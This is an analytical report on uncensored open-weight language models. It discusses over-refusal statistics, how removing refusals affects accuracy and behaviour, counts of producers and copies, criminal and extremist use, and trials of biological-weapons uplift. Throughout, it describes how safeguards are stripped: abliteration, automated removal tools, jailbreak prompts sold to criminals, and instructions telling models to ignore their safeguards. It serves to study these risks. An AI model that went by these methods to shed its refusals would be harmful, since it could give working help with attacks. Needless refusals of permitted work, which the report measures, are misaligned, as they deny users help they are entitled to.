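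The result depends heavily on how often the model refuses harmless requests:

| Harmless requests refused | Needless refusals per 100,000 requests | Share of refusals that stop a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 49% |

The first row supports the defenders of uncensored models, because nearly everyone the model refuses has asked for something harmless. The last row shows how far a developer can reduce refusals of harmless requests while still refusing 95 of the 100 harmful ones.

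The example leaves out the size of the harms. In the first row, the model refuses about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. If each needless refusal means two minutes of rephrasing, those 53 take up less than two hours. That is little time to lose to prevent a poisoning, but a lot to prevent a rude poem. A needless refusal can also do far more harm than a two-minute delay, for example when a defender gets one during an attack. And stopping a request prevents harm only if the person would have acted on the answer and can't easily get it elsewhere.

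Refusals also affect some users more than others, which an average doesn't show. Models may never refuse a person who asks for recipes, but they refused about an eighth of the student defenders' requests. The proportion of harmful requests is probably also different among people who seek out an uncensored model. It could be higher, since the model attracts people whose requests other models refuse, but those people include novelists and security researchers as well as criminals. Nobody can measure the proportion directly, because these models run on users' own computers and no provider sees the requests.

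### What removal does to accuracy and ability

Removing refusals does little damage to a model's general ability. Wuhrmann and colleagues altered Llama 3.3 and tested it before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.3% | 80.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 3.6% | 3.6% or less* |
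| Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | 14.5% | 55.5% |

\* Wuhrmann and colleagues report that the altered model refused none of these requests.

The quality of the altered model's translations fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. The loss on TruthfulQA was larger. The altered model repeated more popular falsehoods, which matters for an argument about access to information. The largest change was the rise in harmful answers. A different, publicly downloadable altered version of the same model answered 82.5% of the harmful requests, so the method of removing refusals affects how much protection is left.

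Models also seem to keep their programming ability when refusals are removed. *Willing but Unable* (2026) tested coding models of three sizes and found that the largest produced valid code at least 95% of the time after removal. The unaltered model scored zero on the same requests only because it refused them all, so the higher score doesn't show that removal improved its programming.

Removing refusals can also change a model's answers to questions it never refused. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested original and altered versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Each version received the same information about 60 Polish companies and was asked whether each share price would rise or fall in the coming week. The original models never refused this task, so an alteration that affected only refusals should have made no difference. Across 21,600 decisions, the altered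 Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often, but neither forecast more accurately.

Each model also had to write a sentence on why its decision might be wrong. Both altered versions used fewer words expressing doubt, and Qwen's rate fell from about 3.5 to 1.3 per hundred words. But Qwen's stated confidence rose while Gemma's fell very slightly, so removal did not consistently make the models more confident. Fafuła chose the list of doubt words after collecting the data, so that result is more tentative than the one on optimism. The same person altered both models, and other people's versions might behave differently. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with Weidmann's claim that removal only makes a model answer.

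### How altered models treat people in distress or anger

Safety tuning also affects how a model responds to someone who may be in danger. Hunter told NPR that the way altered models encourage users was more worrying than the information they give. Some have a "bubbly persona" and call a plan to build a bomb a great idea. Hunter feared the effect on a person with nobody else to talk to.

In 2023, a 404 Media reporter asked one of Hartford's small models a question about suicide. The altered model still gave a warning and a crisis line number at first, but it provided harmful information when the reporter insisted. ChatGPT declined the same question.

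Both accounts are anecdotes, and neither compares an altered model with the original. Unaltered chatbots can fail in the same way, and some parents have accused them of encouraging children to harm themselves. Fafuła's finding on optimism may be relevant, but it concerns share forecasts, not conversations with people in crisis. A proper test would run both versions of a model through the same simulated conversations with distressed and angry users and count how often each encouraged them.

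### Whether these users need full removal

The Swiss court could also have reduced refusals without altering a model. Unaltered Qwen3 refused none of the court's requests. It may carry Chinese political tuning, but that is unlikely to affect the translation of a Swiss assault case. Telling Llama in one sentence that it was an assistant at the court halved its refusals in a sample of 500 requests. A longer instruction that explicitly permitted sensitive content reduced them less, which fits the finding that claims of permission did not help the student defenders.

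Wuhrmann and colleagues still recommend removing refusals from models used in criminal courts, which is reasonable in that setting. A few known employees use the model to translate documents, so it matters little that the model is more likely to answer harmful requests. Removing refusals is riskier when someone publishes the weights for anyone to download.

Developers can also make refusals more precise. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by how much it would contribute to an attack, how much damage could follow, how technically complex it is, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. These criteria would favor answering a request to harden a server, even if it contained the word "exploit". The framework would probably help most of the students Campbell and colleagues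 studied.

Novelists, independent researchers and people who fear their own government may be unable or unwilling to prove their identity to a model provider. Most of them could use an open-weight model that discusses violence, crime and politics freely but declines to give working help with an attack. Such a model would not help police who want to simulate a terrorist attack, because the content they need is dangerous no matter who has it. A provider could instead verify the identity of the police and give them a less restricted model.

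That would meet most of the demand for information, but it would not satisfy Hartford's claim about ownership or Weidmann's about power. Both objected to someone else deciding what the model refuses, and that would still happen even if the decisions were sensible.

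## Who makes uncensored models and what they are used for

By March 2026, more than a thousand accounts had published models altered to remove refusals. Most seem to belong to individuals or small teams. A few accounts repackage other people's models so widely that copies usually remain available after an original is deleted. Unrestricted chat and sexual role-play are among the most commonly advertised uses, though some people also build tools for crime. In the best-documented violent attacks involving AI, however, the attackers used ChatGPT.

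### How many there are

Most public uncensored models are on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, where each release has its own page of files, or repository. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories on 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025 whose names, tags or descriptions contained terms such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, used a similar search and had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the results. The 10a Labs study identified 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, including 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies. The rest were mostly blends of several models.

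Neither total is exact. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also picks up models built for interactive fiction that may still refuse many requests. GPT-5 discarded 30% of 10a Labs' search results as irrelevant, but nobody checked its decisions by hand.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and identified 11,598 models. They trained a program to infer whether a model was uncensored based on the models and data used to make it, then tested a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all were uncensored. But their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are original releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, which account for about 73 million of roughly 179 million downloads. The list also includes R1 1776, which Perplexity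 altered to remove political tuning. The list is therefore a poor guide to how many people want a model without safety refusals.

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The uncensored models made up about 0.4% of the over two million models on Hugging Face at the time.

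An NPR report carried by Michigan Public in May 2026 put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. The security company ThreatDown reported in 2026 that users had downloaded 6,644 models advertised as guardrail-free more than 22 million times in 30 days. That is half of Sokhansanj's all-time total, though the two may have counted differently. Neither download total shows how many people use the models or how often, since one person may download the same files repeatedly and another may download them once and use them every day.

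### What altered models agree to do

A model's name is weak evidence that it never refuses, so Sokhansanj compared 20 altered models with five unaltered ones. The 20 came from the main model families and were chosen with a preference for large, recent releases that run on high-end home computers. DeepSeek R1 drafted 50 unsafe prompts, which Sokhansanj edited. Nearly all were plain requests, such as one for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, and only three attempted a jailbreak.

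GPT-5 labeled the answers, counting both partial and full help as compliance. Its labels matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.3% of a sample of 300 answers. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs cites 74.1% for the altered models, from an earlier preprint of the same study.) Model size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others several times larger.

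Sokhansanj's "unsafe" prompts include both direct requests for harmful instructions and requests based on Chinese regulations, such as writing a poem in praise of Taiwan's sovereignty or drafting a post that questions the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Unaltered models answered a relatively large share of the prompts based on Chinese rules, which raised their average. On direct requests for harmful instructions, compliance rose from practically zero to more than 75% after alteration. The overall averages therefore understate how much altering a model changes its response to criminal requests.

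The altered models Sokhansanj tested still refused or failed to answer a fifth of the prompts. They complied least often with prompts involving prejudice, such as requests to justify racial stereotypes, perhaps because the people who altered them cared less about removing that kind of refusal. The compliance rate doesn't measure whether the answers would work.

### Producers, copiers and deleted models

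10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models, 61% of whom had published only one. Some companies also take part, such as Venice.ai, which sells access to both ordinary and uncensored models. It commissioned an uncensored model from Hartford, and other people then published 73 repackaged versions of it on Hugging Face.

Until late 2025, uncensoring a model required knowing how it worked internally or how to retrain it. Weidmann's program automated the work that November. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

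Automation probably explains most but not all of that increase. The program accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or about 180 of the 338 a month. More than 150 a month came from other or unknown methods, which is still well above the old rate. Some of these may also be the program's work, since many producers do not say how they altered a model.

A separate group of accounts, the redistributors, makes compressed copies of finished models, usually by quantisation, so that they fit on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of producers also redistribute. Each original model has 2.4 compressed copies on average. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals.

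Three accounts made 52% of the copies. The operator of the largest takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users about them. Another account belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, and the uncensored ones are incidental to that work. Much of the copying is therefore done as part of a general conversion service for people who want to run models at home, and the operators may have no opinion about refusals.

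Because of this copying, Hugging Face cannot make a model unavailable by deleting the original. Compressed versions remain on other people's accounts, and some are also available through Ollama, a popular program for running models at home that has its own catalogue. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list had spread from Hugging Face to at least one of five other hosting sites.

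One of the three large accounts, which had made 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs reports that copies of the account's models remain elsewhere, but does not say how many it found. Automation has also made it easier to alter the developer's original again.

A few accounts make so many of the copies that removing them would affect far more of the supply than removing producers one at a time. Sokhansanj found that downloads are also concentrated, with five accounts supplying 60.6% and twenty supplying 85.8%. But converting a model is routine work that others could take over.

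### Why so many start from Chinese models

Versions of Chinese open-weight models made up 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since varied between 43% and 51%. Over the whole period they make up 38% of 10a Labs' collection, and four fifths of those are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Versions of Western models make up 57%, led by Meta's Llama.

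10a Labs attributes the rise to availability. Qwen is among the most widely used open-weight families and comes in sizes that suit home computers, so people who alter models come across it often. The most active producers differ a great deal in which models they start from, which suggests that they are not specifically seeking Chinese ones. For the most prolific producer working with Chinese models, 61% of starting models are Chinese, while for two other leading producers, 83% and 69% are Western. The large redistributors copy both Chinese and Western models without distinction.

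Sokhansanj also found that Qwen's share of uncensored repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and suggested that its good documentation and command of many languages make it attractive to modify. If so, people prefer Qwen because it is convenient rather than because it is Chinese.

10a Labs' explanation is plausible, but the company inferred it from what producers published rather than asking them. A better test would compare the Chinese share of uncensored models with the Chinese share of all modified models, including those adapted for translation or medicine. If the two shares rose together, availability would be enough to explain the trend.

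None of the counts measures how many people altered a Chinese model to remove its political tuning. Someone who wants Qwen to discuss Tiananmen Square may well download the same file as someone who wants it to write phishing emails.

### What people build with them

To study demand, 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. Sexual role-play and storytelling accounted for 92 applications, and nine were dedicated to generating malware.

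10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Its results include no harmless category, so a program that summarises court documents would presumably count as ambiguous, although the Swiss Federal Supreme Court has an ordinary need for one.

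A language model classified the projects in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not check the results against human judgments or measure how often they were wrong. A classifier has to rely mainly on what programmers write about their projects, which can make a project seem more or less harmful than it is. A tool for testing a company's own network looks much like a tool for breaking into someone else's, and a project with a boastful name may be a student's joke. A fraudster has no reason to advertise fraud and can use an ordinary chatbot program to write scam messages.

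Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure after seven days of reading GitHub projects built on the models in their own list.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications found | 1,643 | 229 |
| Who classified them | A language model, in one pass | Two security professionals, who had to agree |
| Judged malicious | 411 (25%) | 14 (6%) |
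| Kinds of application judged malicious | Hacking, fraud, malware, and content that exploits missing safeguards | Sexual role-play and storytelling |
| The remainder | Ambiguous | Mostly benign |

The gap does not prove that the language model overcounted, because the two teams used different lists of models and different definitions, and 10a Labs searched later, after the number of new applications had risen sharply. Still, the share of "malicious" applications depends heavily on who sorts them and what they count as malicious. Lin and colleagues include sexual role-play even when it involves only adults, which many people would not.

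Most of these applications also have small audiences. The 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or an average of seven each. A quarter of the applications therefore does not necessarily account for a quarter of the use.

Commercial websites suggest a similar mix of uses. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 web services used models from their list. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual storytelling. Some offered more than one. Most of the 52 also offered ordinary models, so their customers may not have used the uncensored ones.

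Demand seems to depend more on convenience than on the number of models available. Programmers published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before Weidmann's program multiplied the supply of models, and coincided with improvements to Ollama's catalogue. Hartford's Dolphin family powers 30% of the applications, largely because that catalogue offers it by default. A thousand more uncensored models might therefore change little for users if a few that are easy to use already meet their needs.

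### What criminals use

Criminals have used uncensored models since at least 2023, but they have also been able to jailbreak public models throughout that time. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 AI services offered for malicious purposes, which ran on eight underlying models. Sellers used both uncensored models and jailbreak prompts for getting past the safeguards of public ones, and the researchers recovered 182 of these prompts.

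The seller of WormGPT, one of the best-known criminal chatbots, said it ran on GPT-J, an old base model from EleutherAI. EleutherAI had never trained GPT-J to refuse requests, so the seller had no refusal training to remove.

Lin, Li and colleagues began with 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 about models on their list. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users mostly explained how to build a private alternative to paid criminal chatbots, particularly for malicious code. The count is small, but one good set of instructions can serve many readers, who then have no need to post themselves.

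NPR described a more recent case that the AI security company Alice had found. A user of a cybercrime forum wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Weidmann's program for removing refusals. Nobody has reported whether the first user took the advice or made any calls.

Threat reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that closed models remain more popular with criminals. According to Transmit Security, which sells fraud protection, CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Google's threat researchers found that some products sold underground as private, custom-built models were really commercial AI services behind a different interface. ThreatDown counted thousands of uncensored models but concluded that criminals increasingly rent access to legitimate frontier models.

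This is what we would expect if criminals choose tools the way other people do. A hosted chatbot doesn't require the user to have a powerful computer, and it is usually more capable than a model run on the user's own machine. It may refuse some requests, but probably not a fraudster's request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice.

The companies behind these reports, however, sell security products and benefit when customers worry about AI. Mentions are also a rough measure of use, because a post complaining that ChatGPT refuses to help still counts as a mention of ChatGPT. And people who run models privately have less to discuss with strangers than people who share stolen accounts or new jailbreaks.

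The clearest recorded misuse of uncensored models involves sexual material. Lin and colleagues traced one role-play service with over 14,000 active users to two uncensored open-weight models, which the service had renamed. Journalists had found that it hosted prompts describing child sexual abuse. The service bans such prompts and has begun to remove them, but some users reworded theirs to avoid detection.

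In 2025, the security company UpGuard found similar material on privately run open models while looking for misconfigured systems that exposed users' prompts to the internet. WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) reported that UpGuard found around 400 exposed AI systems, 117 of which were leaking prompts. Two were generating sexual role-play about children. UpGuard did not identify the models as uncensored, and an unaltered open model with weak safety tuning might have produced the same text.

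### Tools used in extremist violence

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the largest public count of violent cases in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). Its tracker covers incidents in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". By July 2026 the organisation had recorded more than 30 public cases involving at least 11 AI tools, and linked them to more than 70 deaths.

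The tracker covers terrorism, violent extremism and other mass violence, so some of the cases may have no political motive. A link to a death does not mean that the attack would have failed without AI. Most importantly for uncensored models, the published totals don't separate open tools from closed ones. Eleven tools could include several uncensored models or none. (Tech Against Terrorism has also tested how models respond to terrorist requests, which is evidence about what they would do rather than what attackers have used.)

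Individual cases give a partial answer. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes three cases from 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, identifies the tool used in the Las Vegas case from investigation logs. SOFX's *Eight of ten AI chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks* identifies the tool used in the Finnish case from court records.

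| Case | Reported use of AI | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion in Las Vegas, January 2025 | Guidance on explosives and on evading police | ChatGPT, a closed chatbot |
| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Drafting a manifesto and preparing the attack | ChatGPT, a closed chatbot |
| Explosive device thrown onto subway tracks, New York, June 2025 | Help in making the device, according to the suspect | Not named |
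| Post in a pro-ISIS chat room, reported in May 2026 | Research on explosives for an attack on Trump Tower, according to the user | An unnamed "uncensored" AI |

The chat-room post is the only one of the four that mentions an uncensored model. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found the post, and NPR reported it. The only source for the story is an anonymous user who had reasons to boast, and NPR did not report any attack. The user could have altered a model at home, used a website that calls itself uncensored, or invented the story.

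The attackers in Las Vegas and Pirkkala got help from ChatGPT, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. That weakens any claim that such violence depends on uncensored models. Uncensored models could still do harm, because a person who gets some help from ChatGPT might get more from a model that never refuses. GNET says it is hard to tell what AI contributed to any of the three attacks.

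### Why the record is incomplete

Nearly all the evidence about misuse comes from settings where someone can monitor how a model is used. OpenAI, for example, can read and store ChatGPT conversations and give them to the police. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooter who allegedly planned an attack with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the police, but the company did not. When someone runs a model at home, no provider can report them.

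This difference could distort the record considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators discover half of the plots that involve a closed chatbot and a tenth of those that involve a local model. If they report 20 closed-chatbot plots and one local-model plot, the true totals would be 40 and 10. Local models would account for a fifth of all plots but less than a twentieth of the reported ones.

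Nobody knows how often investigators detect the use of an uncensored model in a crime, and the rate probably varies with the type of crime. After a violent attack, the police usually seize the attacker's computer. The most common size for an uncensored model's repository is about 16 gigabytes, so an examiner who looked for one would have a good chance of finding it. The absence of such models from the records of the best-documented attacks is therefore some evidence that the attackers did not use them. A similar absence is much weaker evidence in fraud cases, because victims seldom learn who deceived them, let alone which program wrote the message.

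Court records describe what people did months or years earlier, and the 2025 attacks all took place before November, when removing refusals became much easier. Both are of little help in predicting what attackers will choose now that the process is automated and open models are more capable.

*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, comes closest to observing private use directly. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that ran models through Ollama and were reachable from the public internet. At least 201 of them, or about one in 870, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards.

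That is a minimum, because the researchers could read the instructions for only about a quarter of the models, according to Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. They judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm. An altered model needs no instruction to drop its safeguards, so it may not appear in either figure. The scan could also reach only computers that their owners had left open to strangers, and a careful criminal would not do that.

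The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence in either direction. Misuse of uncensored models could be common and still go unreported, since most of it would leave no trace that anyone collects. But critics can't treat the lack of reports as a sign of widespread hidden crime, because novelists and security researchers who use these models at home are just as hard to see. Tech Against Terrorism could reduce the uncertainty by publishing which tool each case in its tracker involved, and police forces could help by recording any model files they find on seized computers.

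## Whether uncensored models help with biological, chemical and terrorist attacks

An uncensored model usually answers questions about weapons that the original model would refuse, but there is much less evidence that the answers help anyone carry out an attack. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI models from mid-2025 completed the core tasks about as rarely as novices with only the internet. Too few people completed the tasks for the trial to rule out a substantial benefit, and open-weight models have since become more capable than the models it used.

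### What an altered model would have to add

A model that explains how to make a weapon adds no danger if the person asking could have learned the same thing just as easily elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that studies of misuse should measure marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that of the search engines, closed models and older tools people already have. Under its six-step framework, a researcher names the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, shows what risk the open model adds, considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions behind the result.

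Kapoor and colleagues found six of the seven studies they reviewed incomplete by this standard. They concluded that those studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong. The framework does not always favour openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images of real people made without consent, they found a considerable marginal risk, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce and had already harmed victims.

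A formula makes the central comparison explicit:

Added harm = (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × L

N is the number of attempted attacks in a given period, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the loss if it does. The subscript 1 means a world with the altered model, and 0 means the same world without it. The world without it still has search engines, closed chatbots and older uncensored models.

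Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there would be 20 attempts at a biological attack without the altered model, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 20 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 200.

| What the altered model changes | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected deaths | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0.1% | 200 | 0 |
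| Attempts only | 30 | 0.1% | 300 | 100 |
| Chance of success only | 20 | 0.2% | 400 | 200 |
| Both | 30 | 0.2% | 600 | 400 |

People who defend uncensored models mostly deny that p changes. They argue that the information is already public, that the laboratory work is the hard part, and that a determined attacker could jailbreak a closed model anyway. Critics argue that a model raises p if it keeps correcting an attacker's mistakes, and raises N if it encourages people in private. Hardly anyone disputes that L could be enormous for a pandemic virus, so a small change in p matters far more for a pandemic virus than for a knife attack. If L were 10 deaths instead of 10,000, the increase in the last row of the table would be 0.4 deaths instead of 400. The formula keeps L fixed, although a model could also raise it by helping someone choose a deadlier plan.

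### A hackathon without a control group

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models...* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes the first well-known experiment on uncensored models and biological weapons. Hackathon participants asked the original version of Meta's Llama 2 and a version with its refusals removed how to obtain and release a pandemic virus, and made their malicious purpose clear. The experiment did not measure marginal risk. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were at first.

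Jeff Kaufman, a colleague of some of the researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, objected that it was unclear which of two claims the paper was making. The first was that people can easily remove the safeguards from public weights, which Kaufman thought the experiment demonstrated well. The second was that the altered model already gave people important help towards causing a pandemic. Testing the second claim would have required a control group working without a language model, which the hackathon didn't have. Kaufman guessed that such a group would have done quite a bit worse in the hour allowed, but noted that a prediction market put the chance of this at only 17%.

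Kapoor and colleagues made a similar criticism, pointing out that much of the information was available online without a model. They cited two early studies, by RAND and OpenAI, that did compare people using language models with people using only the internet. Neither found a significant difference. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students. Plans made with the model scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students.

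Gopal and colleagues were mainly making a prediction about later models, however, so weak results from 2023 and 2024 could not refute it.

### OpenAI's worst-case versions of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested the prediction on gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified gpt-oss as a skilled and well-funded attacker might. They removed its refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology. They compared the modified model with three Chinese open-weight models and with a version of o3, OpenAI's closed model, that did not refuse.

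On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than human experts. But the altered version was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access.

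OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had judged o3 to be below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the altered gpt-oss was also below it, for both biological and chemical weapons. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues therefore thought the release might slightly increase biological capabilities but would not significantly advance the frontier.

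This is better evidence than the hackathon because OpenAI tested the model after altering it and compared it with rival models. Wallace and colleagues also point out that they didn't alter the rival models, which could be more dangerous if altered than they were in the tests. If so, gpt-oss added even less to the existing risk.

But the study involved no novices, so it measured the model's knowledge rather than what a person could do with it. OpenAI was also judging its own release. The conclusion depends heavily on the date. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, another of its closed products, as "High" in biology, and Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards for similar reasons. Open-weight models follow closed ones quickly, so an altered model with comparable knowledge was probably not far off.

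### Novices at a computer

Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to base estimates of biological risk on experiments. Their results differed considerably, mainly because one trial took place at a computer and the other in a laboratory.

The computer-based trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave eight sets of difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use several leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

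Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices could have used them more effectively.

About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. An uncensored model adds less if closed models already answer such questions. But the participants were working on test questions, and a person who asks for help with an actual attack may be refused more often.

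The trial was small, and ten of the 57 people did all of the multiple-choice and written work. It also tested only whether people could answer questions, and someone who can choose the right laboratory procedure from a list may still be unable to carry it out.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups spent four hours each weekday in a laboratory, working on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the people who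 assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people did so with AI and five without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
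| Grew cells successfully, counting only regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

When everyone was counted, AI made no statistically significant difference, by the usual threshold of P < 0.05, to the main outcome or to any single task. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner and did slightly better on four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend.

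Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the invented example, with the number of attempts kept at 20, that range means anything from 52 fewer deaths to 324 more, with a central estimate of 84 more. AI probably doesn't triple novices' chance of success, but it could either hinder them or help them enough to be a concern.

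The trial was inconclusive because the work was much harder than its designers had expected. They had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result does not prove that AI doesn't help.

Hong and colleagues tested ordinary closed models rather than uncensored ones, but they switched off the safety classifiers, which are separate filters that normally block some biology questions. This makes their trial closer to a test of an uncensored model than a trial of an ordinary chatbot would be. An uncensored open-weight model from the same period would probably have helped less, since the best open models were less capable than the closed ones. No trial seems to have compared an altered model with its original, which would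 be the most direct way to measure the effect of removing refusals.

Active Site gave the trial's participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find without attracting attention. But the participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, whereas an attacker could take years or recruit someone with experience. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the trial's researchers, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

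### Why the novices failed

Models already did very well on biology tests when the trial began. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The novices may have done poorly because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If so, better models may not help much. Or the models may have given bad advice, which newer models could correct.

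*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives evidence for the second explanation. The three researchers and a colleague, working for SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, all of which they could do at a computer.

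Only 29 people in the AI group used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, many of whom had requested the right pieces along with others and then used the wrong ones. That count implied a success rate of only 21%, which made it seem that most had failed for lack of practical skill.

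The models often gave wrong advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Newer models also handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial would be more likely to find a benefit. However, 17 of the 29 people who had everything right on paper still failed, so practical skill remained a serious obstacle. The 29 may also have been more careful or able than the rest, so correcting the others' choices might not have given them the same success rate.

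The participants' opinions fit both explanations. People in the AI group became less convinced over time that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching.

### Experts and newer models

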